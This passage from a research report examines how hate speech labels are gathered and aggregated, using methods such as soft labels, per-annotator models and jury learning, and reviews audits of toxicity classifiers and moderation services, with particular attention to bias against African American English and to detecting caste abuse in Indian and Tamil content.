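| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
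| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not raise agreement. Many dataset builders give annotators little more than that, so they collect a mixture of personal opinions and treat it as if the annotators had applied a rule.

Annotators can agree closely while applying a bad rule. If detailed guidelines never mentioned caste, all 20 annotators could agree that "go and mend shoes" was harmless. Röttger and colleagues note that writing guidelines means choosing which belief to encode, and that this choice may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in making it. A platform could first run a descriptive survey that includes many Dalits, use the results to write its rule, and then have annotators apply the rule prescriptively.

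Prescriptive labels are more useful if annotators also record which guideline they relied on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. When Meta dropped its ban on claims that one group is better than another, these records would have shown which labels in a dataset needed to change, without anyone having to reread the posts.

### Publishing every label

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is for the dataset builder to publish every judgement as its own row in a table. Each row contains the post, a code for the annotator, the label and, where it is safe, some facts about the annotator's background. The Uli project released its individual labels this way, though without each annotator's caste.

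If a dataset includes each annotator's label, its users can take a majority vote, count only certain annotators, or look for posts that divide people. This leaves the decision to them and doesn't help a moderator who has to decide today whether to remove a post. Publishing individual labels also makes annotators easier to identify, which is a particular risk for Dalits who hide their caste.

### Training on the share of annotators

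A dataset builder can also replace the single label with the share of annotators who chose each answer, known as a soft label. If two of five annotators mark a post hateful, its soft label is 0.4. Developers train a model to predict this share, typically by minimising the cross-entropy:

loss = −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here q is the share of annotators who marked the post hateful and p is the model's prediction. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so if 40% of annotators marked the post hateful, training moves the prediction toward 0.4 rather than rounding it down to "harmless".

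For the invented insult, a well-trained model would predict about 0.27. The moderator still has to decide how large a share justifies removing a post. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the insult up, and a threshold of 0.25 would remove it, along with posts that a quarter of people dislike for reasons unrelated to caste. The share also doesn't show who objected, so a post that nearly all Dalits and few others find hateful can have the same soft label as a crude joke that offends about a quarter of every group.

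Soft labels from small panels are also rough, because with three annotators the share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. In the example, all three would miss the insult about 39% of the time, and the dataset would then record no disagreement.

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition tested how well current systems predict such shares on four tasks, none of them about toxicity (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The closest task was judging whether Twitter and Reddit replies in nine languages were ironic. The best-scoring system missed the true share by an average of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 26 for a baseline that gave every reply the most common distribution.

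### Predicting each annotator separately

Instead of predicting a share, a model can predict what each annotator would say. In the design that *Dealing with Disagreements* uses, one part of the model converts the text into a list of numbers, and all annotators share this part. Each annotator then has a separate output that turns those numbers into a predicted label. Training minimises

total loss = sum of ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ)) over every text i that annotator j labelled

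where yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave text i, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the prediction for that annotator, and ℓ measures the error. The annotators don't all have to label the same texts. On seven subjective tasks, this design did as well as or better than the baseline models.

Giving a model a separate output for each annotator becomes impractical when thousands of annotators each label a few posts. Some newer models instead represent each annotator as a short list of numbers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which worked better than either majority voting or modelling everyone separately. Grouping might help with labelling caste insults, because annotators who notice them could be grouped without disclosing their caste. This would work only if the dataset contained enough caste insults to show which annotators agree about them.

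Large language models make the procedure simpler still. The winning system in the 2025 competition, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into the prompt, followed by the new text, and asked for that person's label. The runner-up, described by Ignatev, Li and colleagues in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), used ten examples per annotator. Both systems then added up the individual predictions to get soft labels, so a good model of individuals can also model the group.

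The accuracy of these predictions varies a good deal. On sarcasm, which annotators rated from 1 to 6, the winner's average error was 16% of the scale's range, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common rating. On irony, it predicted the wrong label 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than this baseline on irony.

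*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets, several of them about hate speech or toxicity. The methods made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more often with others who rated the same text. So the people a majority vote overrides also tend to be the people these models predict worst, though the models are at least designed to represent them.

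Even perfect predictions would leave the moderator with a list of individual opinions. If the moderator followed the majority, the invented insult would stay up.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of whose opinions count an explicit step. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, start with a dataset that records each annotator's labels and some background information, and train a model to predict every annotator. The procedure for a new post is then:

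1. A moderator states the jury's composition, such as six women and six men, or four Dalits and eight people from other castes.
2. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the post and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the researchers' tests) and takes the median result as the verdict.

The repeated draws keep a few unusual jurors from deciding the outcome. They also show how often another jury with the same composition would reach a different verdict.

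Gordon and colleagues tested this on about 107,000 social media comments that American annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Predictions from a standard classifier, which gives one prediction for everyone, differed from individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for the jury model. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

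The researchers then asked volunteers who moderate communities on Discord and Reddit to design juries of 12, and analysed 16 of these juries. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Compared with the standard classifier, the juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that annotators had already disagreed about. The composition of a jury therefore affects decisions in practice, but the study couldn't show whether the new decisions were better because there was no agreed right answer to compare them with.

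The moderator still has to choose the jury's composition and the score at which to act. In the invented example, giving Dalits two of the three seats would raise the chance of a "hateful" verdict from 18% to 85%, provided the model predicted the jurors' judgements correctly.

### How well demographics predict a person's labels

People in the same group often think differently, but choosing jurors by caste, race or gender seems to assume that they think alike. Agreement among Black and LGBTQ+ annotators on reclaimed slurs, for example, was low. Several studies have also found that demographics poorly predict how an individual will label a text.

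In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on nearly 150,000 ratings by 2,614 annotators, covering offensiveness and four other subjective judgements. Including each annotator's age, gender, race and education in the input improved the model's predictions slightly, but including only a code number for the annotator improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably with annotators whose labels were not in the training data.

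The researchers then compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique with those whose combination was common, and found that demographics helped mainly with the unique ones. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

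*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using richer profiles, which also included political ideology and sexuality. The table gives its F1 scores for predicting individual labels. F1 combines the share of a model's "hateful" or "toxic" predictions that are right with the share of such labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

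| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Combined demographic profile | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin argue that separate outputs do badly because each annotator supplies too few labels, often about 20, and that a demographic profile lets the model learn from similar people. This is plausible, but they divided their data by text, so nearly every annotator in the hate speech test also appeared in training. The model could have used the detailed profiles to identify individual annotators here too. A test on new annotators would show whether it does learn from similar people.

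Other recent results mostly favour past behaviour over demographics as a predictor. In the 2025 competition, the winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels produced large gains while demographics made a negligible difference, although another team's smaller model benefited from nationality and ethnicity. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tried to predict Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographics were the most useful kind of personal information, but five of the user's own comments on similar cases worked better.

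This evidence counts most heavily against asking a language model to answer "as a Dalit woman" without any labels from Dalit women. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* found that models given such personas had biases that differed significantly from those of the people they were imitating. Adding attributes to the persona doesn't reliably help, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that it can reduce agreement with human labels.

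The objection applies less to jury learning because it predicts each juror's labels from their own past labels as well as their demographics. When Gordon and colleagues removed the annotators' identities and kept only their groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. But past labels are limited too, because they reflect the conditions in which someone gave them. Munir and colleagues found that annotators gave higher harm ratings if they had first read a story and discussed their own lives, and could reread an account of that conversation while labelling.

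### Groups with few labels

A model can't learn from Dalit annotators who aren't in the dataset, and even large datasets can contain too little data for small groups. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* used about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 people, but its results for some minorities were still not statistically significant.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough to tell whether a group difference explains a disagreement over that comment. But their measure needs at least three people from a group, and if a tenth of the annotator pool is Dalit, a random panel of 20 would include three or more Dalits only about a third of the time. Dataset builders would therefore have to recruit Dalits deliberately, at a higher rate than their share of the population.

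Gordon and colleagues' system does not fill a seat if the dataset has too few people of the requested kind, and prompts the moderator to collect more data. This is better than inventing a juror, but it would rule out a jury with four Scheduled Caste seats in the pilot study of Indian election tweets, which had only three Scheduled Caste annotators.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that models predict a person's labels less accurately when that person has labelled fewer texts. A Dalit annotator who labels 50 posts may therefore be worth including even if others label 500. The result applies to people who have already supplied some labels, so it doesn't remove the need to recruit Dalit annotators.

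### Who chooses the jury

A moderator can choose a bad jury as easily as a good one. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's own. They suggest that platforms publish the jury's composition and let people affected by it argue for changes.

Their main reply is that a majority vote also has a jury, though nobody chose its makeup. In their study, 74% of the annotators behind the standard classifier were white. When dominant-caste graduates label most of an Indian dataset, they hold most of the votes, whether or not the dataset's builders intended this.

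Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury to suit the post, for instance by adding women when a tweet contains "#metoo". This is harder to do for caste. A similar rule could add Dalit jurors for any post containing the word "Dalit", but it would not add them for "OK Bhimer". The system would have to detect that such a post was about caste before it could add the jurors most likely to notice. Permanent Dalit seats would avoid this problem but would give Dalits extra weight on posts that have nothing to do with caste.

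### Telling errors from opinions

Some disagreement is just error. Xu and Jurgens cite research that found annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model that reproduces each annotator's labels will also reproduce their mistakes, and a minority label isn't right merely because few annotators chose it.

Dataset builders can catch some errors by showing annotators the same post twice. If a person marks a post containing "quotawala" hateful on Monday and harmless on Thursday, neither label is strong evidence of a settled view. Repeating posts wouldn't catch someone who consistently misunderstands a word.

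Annotators' explanations can help distinguish mistakes from real disagreements. For VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, and gave a reason for each label. They then judged whether each label and its reason were valid. The same method would suit caste insults well. A Dalit annotator could write that "Bhim" refers to Ambedkar, and the other two members of the panel could reconsider. If they then agreed that the post was hateful, they had missed the reference. If they understood the reference and still called the post harmless, the disagreement would be about values, and another vote would not resolve it.

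## What classifiers learn from the labels

A simple classifier (a program trained on labelled texts) gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + …))

Here b is a baseline and each w is the weight of one word in the text. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

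Suppose a classifier looks only for the word "Dalit", and annotators marked as toxic 60 of the 100 training posts that contain it. The best-fitting weight gives every post containing the word a toxicity score of 0.6, including a student's announcement that she is the first Dalit in her village to pass an exam.

The annotators in this example may have made no mistakes. The dataset's builder could have searched for abuse and found 60 real attacks on Dalits, and the classifier would still penalise the student. Wrong labels can cause the same harm if, for example, annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness and the classifier learns to treat the dialect's words as signs of toxicity.

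A word that never appears in the training data has no weight, so the classifier scores the post as though the word weren't there. More recent classifiers start from language models trained on a lot of unlabelled text, which helps them with unfamiliar words but also means they pick up whatever associations that text contains.

### African American English

Two studies from 2019 showed that classifiers can learn bias against a dialect from the labels. One of them, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets repeated the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect or if its writer identified as African American.

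The researchers then told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in ("dialect priming" in Sap's 2019 study), and the annotators became significantly less likely to label it offensive. Since the tweets had not changed, some of the original bias must have come from how annotators read them.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-weighting classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language was mostly "black-aligned" or "white-aligned". They identified these users with the results of an earlier project, which had matched tweets' locations with census data to learn which words were typical of Black and white neighbourhoods. The table shows how often each classifier applied some of its negative labels.

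| Who labelled the training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| American crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

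Activists' labels produced nearly as large a ratio as crowdworkers' labels, so choosing annotators who care about discrimination did not remove the disparity. The only label that a classifier applied significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism", from a fifth dataset, and it applied that label to well under 1% of the tweets in either group.

Nobody had checked which of the test tweets were abusive. So the higher rates could reflect a real difference in what people wrote, although the researchers had expected more racist hate speech in the white-aligned tweets. To test this, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word, the first classifier in the table labelled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

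That word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. Tweets containing it account for about 1.3 percentage points of the 4.9% (0.0225 × 0.578) and 0.1 points of the 1.9%. Without those tweets, the rates are about 3.7% and 1.8%. One reclaimed word accounts for a large part of the gap, but black-aligned tweets without it still received the label about twice as often.

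Davidson and colleagues suspect that how the dataset builders collected tweets also contributed. Some searched Twitter for words from a lexicon of slurs. A few of those words are common in African American English, so the searches returned many tweets in that dialect, which annotators often marked offensive.

Researchers have had some success in reducing bias against African American English. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signs of the dialect. It wrongly flagged far fewer texts in the dialect and lost little accuracy. Other developers may not have adopted such methods. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested a range of tools on YouTube comments, tweets and transcribed interviews, and found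 that most of the tools were biased against the dialect.

### Words from seven countries

In the 2019 studies, researchers could look for bias against African American English because they already knew which words were typical of it. No comparable word list exists for most countries. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find the relevant words without a list and tried it on Perspective API. The table shows some of their examples from India. Each row compares two sentences that are identical except for the word or phrase shown.

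| First version | Score | Second version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tamilian" (a Tamil person) | 0.74 | "Californian" | 0.17 |
| "muslims" | 0.67 | "people" | 0.36 |
| "presstitutes" | 0.18 | "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi obscenity | 0.10 | Its English equivalent | 0.97 |

A forum that flagged comments scoring above 0.5 would flag "You are a Tamilian!" and let the Hindi obscenity through. The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how common such errors are.

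The researchers collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and scored them with Perspective. For each country, they looked for words that were unusually common in tweets scored as toxic. To exclude swear words used everywhere, they kept only words that were also more common in that country's toxic tweets than in other countries'. This left 666 words for India.

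A word can be common in tweets that Perspective scores as toxic because the word itself raises the score, or because abusive people use it a lot. To separate these cases, the researchers wrote 33 sentences about a "person", ranging from harmless ("The person is there", which scored 0.05) to hostile ("Person sucks", 0.89). They then replaced "person" with each of the words (all nouns or names in this step) and recorded the 33 new scores for each.

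**Grouping words by their effect.** A standard clustering method then sorted the words into four groups by the pattern of their scores.

| Effect on the 33 sentences | Examples from India |
|---|---|
| Raises scores, mostly in the middle of the range | "muslim", "hindu", "feminist" |
| Raises every sentence to a high score | "bastards", "morons" |
| Raises the lower scores, with less effect on the higher ones | "terrorist", "presstitute" |
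| Changes little | "journalist", "child", "congi" |

The first group contains words that Perspective seems to penalise unfairly. The third and fourth include local insults that it recognises only weakly or misses, such as "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party.

The researchers recruited 25 local raters in each country except Jamaica, where they couldn't find any. Five raters judged how offensive each word was. The Indian raters found the first group of words no more offensive than the fourth, although Perspective treated the two very differently. They found the third group more offensive than the fourth, as the researchers had predicted.

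Nigeria was an exception. Raters there found the first group more offensive than the fourth and slightly more offensive than the third. This isn't very surprising, because the Nigerian version of the first group included "junkie" and "maggot" as well as "feminist".

The method begins with tweets that Perspective has already scored as toxic. It found the Hindi obscenity because people often use it alongside words that Perspective detects, but it would miss a coded taunt that appears only in politely worded tweets. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that their Indian raters may over-represent the middle class and the upper castes, who might not know an insult aimed at Dalits or object to it.

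#### Trying to remove the bias

The researchers couldn't retrain Perspective, so they trained their own classifier on comments that Jigsaw had released publicly. This classifier had similar biases. They tried deleting every training comment that contained any of 120 suspect words, replacing those words with a blank marker, and training further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word.

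None of these made much difference to the bias. Deletion also lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.70 to 0.60. A classifier that had seen no labelled examples of these words still treated them unfairly, so the researchers attributed the bias to the language model it was built on. The bias could also have come from related words left in the data. In either case, correcting the labels for a list of known words would not have been enough to remove it.

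### What Perspective was for, and where it ended up

Jigsaw built Perspective to help websites run less toxic forums and comment sections. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to evaluate their language models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models.

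Jigsaw advised Perspective's users to have human moderators review its scores, which is feasible for a comment section but not for a developer filtering billions of sentences. Perspective's mistakes therefore carry over into the developer's new model, and testing that model with Perspective doesn't reveal them. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop in classifier research, where Perspective supplied both the training labels and the standard for judging the result.

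Perspective scores from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The scores for "Tamilian" and the Hindi obscenity may also have changed since 2021.

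Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or exactly how they worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

In early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but it closes at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped considering requests from new users in February and is not directly helping existing users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will let researchers study its errors on those texts but not on new ones.

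### Audits of services in use

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers AutoMod, an automatic filter for viewers' chat messages. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up channels that only they could see and sent more than 107,000 English comments from four hate speech datasets through the filter. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. On two datasets of implicit hate, it caught about 6 or 7%.

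The researchers then took 110 offensive comments that contained no slurs and AutoMod had missed. When they replaced each reference to a group with a slur for the same group, AutoMod blocked every comment. Blocking them was right, since a slur makes an insult worse, but the originals were already offensive and only the added slurs changed the outcome.

Twitch's rules allow people to use sensitive words in an empowering way when their intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod followed this policy, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences containing them, such as educational ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates apply only to sentences built around sensitive phrases, and AutoMod allowed 84% of the non-hateful comments across the four datasets.

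AutoMod also appeared to process each message in isolation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments, and when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. A filter that works this way can't use the post above "OK Bhimer" to interpret the reply.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five moderation services that companies can plug into their own sites. The tests ran between March and August 2024, so the providers may have changed their models since. The table gives error rates on two of the four datasets, one of short posts with explicit hate and one focused on implicit hate and stereotypes.

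| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service flagged more harmless posts in the first dataset and missed more hateful ones in the second. We would expect this from systems that depend heavily on particular words. Those words included the names of groups. In a test on 400 mostly machine-written statements about Jews, half of them toxic, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

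#### Bad scores or a bad threshold

A service can miss harmful posts because it scores them too low relative to harmless posts, or because its threshold is too high. Researchers separate these problems with a measure called AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of harmful posts caught against the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful post scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

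Suppose two harmful posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.1. Matching each harmful post with each harmless one gives four pairs. The harmful post scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

On the mostly machine-written dataset, Perspective missed 75% of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. But its AUC was 0.83, which means it usually scored a toxic statement higher than a harmless one. A user could have caught many more toxic statements by lowering the threshold.

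### Five open systems in eleven languages

The commercial audit and the Twitch audit tested only English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) compared a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models across eleven languages. Guard models are language models trained to judge whether a message is safe. The three tested were PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard.

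All three researchers have a financial or professional interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding run Tuteliq, which builds systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. They didn't test any Tuteliq product, but the company would benefit if people accepted their view that systems should judge what a message does rather than how it is worded. They have released their code and each system's outputs, so others can check the results.

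The test sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native speakers wrote or checked. The researchers used implicit hate, which has no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and harmless text that resembles hate, such as a reply quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. They used AUC to measure how well each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones, and compared the results with those of the native speakers who had labelled the sentences when the tests were made. An annotator gives only a yes or no, so an annotator's AUC is the average of the share of hateful sentences marked hateful and the share of harmless sentences marked harmless.

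In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Neither the word list nor the classifier did much better than chance in any language. The table shows AUCs for the guard models in seven of the eleven languages.

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
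| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Three of the four exceptions were in French, and the fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The models look good in French mainly because people disagreed with the labels. Native speakers judged 55% of the French sentences labeled harmless to be hateful.

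In nine languages, the larger guard models did much better than the small one, with the average AUC rising from 0.65 to 0.81. They did only slightly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in Latin letters, which is how many people write it online. PolyGuard's training data included both languages. The native speakers' results show that the Arabic and Hindi sentences were readable.

Sabadin and colleagues also show that a single error rate can mislead. The large Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate for any language, but it missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi, more than in any other language. Someone who looked only at over-flagging would conclude that the model treated Hindi speakers best.

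The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of that hate, which the researchers take as evidence that a system can handle Hindi in Latin letters. But it also flagged 58% of the harmless Hindi sentences, which means much of its success came from flagging most sentences of either kind. Its AUC of 0.64 was still better than the guard models' 0.54.

The test was hard and unusual for guard models, which developers built to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. The comparison also left out hate that contains slurs, which these models might detect more easily. The sentences are artificial, and many are variations on a few templates. The results are therefore poor estimates of how often guard models would misclassify real posts. They are better evidence that larger models can improve a great deal in some languages and hardly at all in others, since every model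 was tested on the same sentences.

### Why some of the gap is always chance

The gap between a system's highest and lowest measured error rates across languages will be above zero even if the system serves every language equally well. This matters because the gap is a natural way to summarise such results.

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests 100 sentences per language. The number of errors will vary by luck. The standard deviation of each measured rate is

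√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. In ten draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is 3.08 × 3, or about 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure from a simulation. One language might appear to have a 6% error rate and another 15%, and a headline could call the second badly served, when the only difference was which sentences happened to be in the test.

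The expected gap grows with the number of languages, from 3.4 points for two to 11.1 for twenty. Testing more sentences reduces the gap slowly. With 400 sentences per language instead of 100, the expected gap for ten languages is still 4.6 points.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. It works badly here because the gap, the highest rate minus the lowest, can't be negative. In the researchers' simulations, when the true gap was zero, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included zero. They recommend instead shuffling the results between languages many times to see how large a gap arises when language makes no difference. The table compares the gaps they found with the gaps expected by chance, in percentage points.

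| System | Gap in implicit hate missed | Expected by chance | Gap in harmless text flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 45.7 | 19.7 | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Toxicity classifier | 35.7 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 10.1 |
| Large Qwen3Guard | 68.6 | 23.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| PolyGuard | 39.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |

The differences in missed hate are real for all four systems, though less certain for the classifier (p = 0.03). For the two guard models, the differences in over-flagging are no larger than chance would produce.

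This weakens Sabadin and colleagues' conclusion that PolyGuard is particularly likely both to flag harmless sentences and to miss implicit hate in Arabic. It flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate, its second highest. The finding about missed hate still stands, but the data don't show that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic more than other languages. One of the eleven languages had to have the highest rate, and the spread between them was no wider than chance would explain.

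Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 20% in one language and 10% in the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 200 harmful and 200 harmless sentences per language. If the higher rate were 15%, the researcher would need about 800 of each. These figures assume that the sentences are independent, but HateCheck's roughly 140 implicitly hateful sentences per language come from only about 20 templates, and a classifier that misreads one sentence from a template is likely to misread the others.

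## How well automated systems recognise caste abuse

The best public tests of systems trained to detect caste abuse are two competitions on Tamil comments, held in 2024 and 2025. The top scores were fairly high, but they also count abuse of migrants, so they don't measure how well the winners did on caste alone. Most other research on caste and language models studies what models say about caste, not whether they can recognise abuse in someone else's post.

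### The Tamil competitions

*Overview of Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection* (Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2024) describes 7,875 Tamil YouTube comments. Each has a single yes-or-no label for hate speech about caste or migration, and 3,005 (38%) are labelled hateful. The organisers gave teams most of the labelled comments for training and withheld the labels of 1,575 others for the final test. Fifty-one teams signed up and 15 submitted results.

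The organisers ranked teams by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless comments. The best team scored 0.82 and the last 0.38. A program that called every comment harmless would also have scored 0.38, because its F1 score would be about 0.76 for harmless comments and 0 for hateful ones.

In 2025 the best of 17 teams scored 0.88, but this may not be a real improvement on 0.82, because the two scores come from different test sets. *SSN_IT_HATE@LT-EDI-2025* (Maria Nancy C, Radha N and Swathika R, 2025) lists training, development and test sets that also add up to 7,875 comments, so the organisers probably divided the same comments in a new way. If so, a team that had kept the labelled comments from 2024 could have trained on some of the comments in the 2025 test, though there is no sign that any team did.

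The organisers attribute the winning score to a combination of several language models, but the winning team's paper, *CUET_N317@LT-EDI2025* (2025), attributes it to a single model already adapted to Tamil hate speech. If the team is right, earlier training on Tamil hate speech may have helped more than combining general-purpose models.

#### Who labelled the comments

*Findings of the Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection* (Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives details about the annotators that the 2024 overview leaves out. Three people proficient in Tamil labelled each comment independently. They came from both dominant and historically marginalised castes, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.834.

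An alpha of 0.834 is very high for this kind of work. Because 38% of comments were hateful, two labels drawn at random would differ about 47% of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.62). This alpha means annotators disagreed about a sixth as often, on roughly 8% of comparisons. With three annotators per comment, they would have split on about 12% of comments.

This is some evidence that people from different castes can apply the same label consistently. But the organisers don't break down the labels by the annotators' caste, and the three people who judged a given comment may all have come from dominant castes.

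The comments may also have been unusually easy to judge. The organisers found them under videos about caste and migration, by searching for terms such as caste names and a word for North Indians. Annotators therefore knew what to look for, and people commenting on such videos probably name castes openly more often than people elsewhere. The organisers also removed comments of fewer than three words, which would have excluded "OK Bhimer".

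#### What one label for caste and migration hides

Suppose that 70% of the hateful test comments attack migrants and 30% attack a caste. A system that catches 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second would catch 84.5% overall. It would rank well while missing two in five casteist comments. These figures are invented, but the published scores don't rule out a similar gap.

The combined label can also lead a system to wrongly associate caste names with hate speech. One of the organisers' examples of hate speech about migration calls for banishing North Indians. Its writer also says, in Tamil, "I am a Parayan", naming a Dalit caste. A classifier trained on this comment becomes slightly more likely to treat "Parayan" as a sign of hate, although the Dalit is the writer and the targets are migrants.

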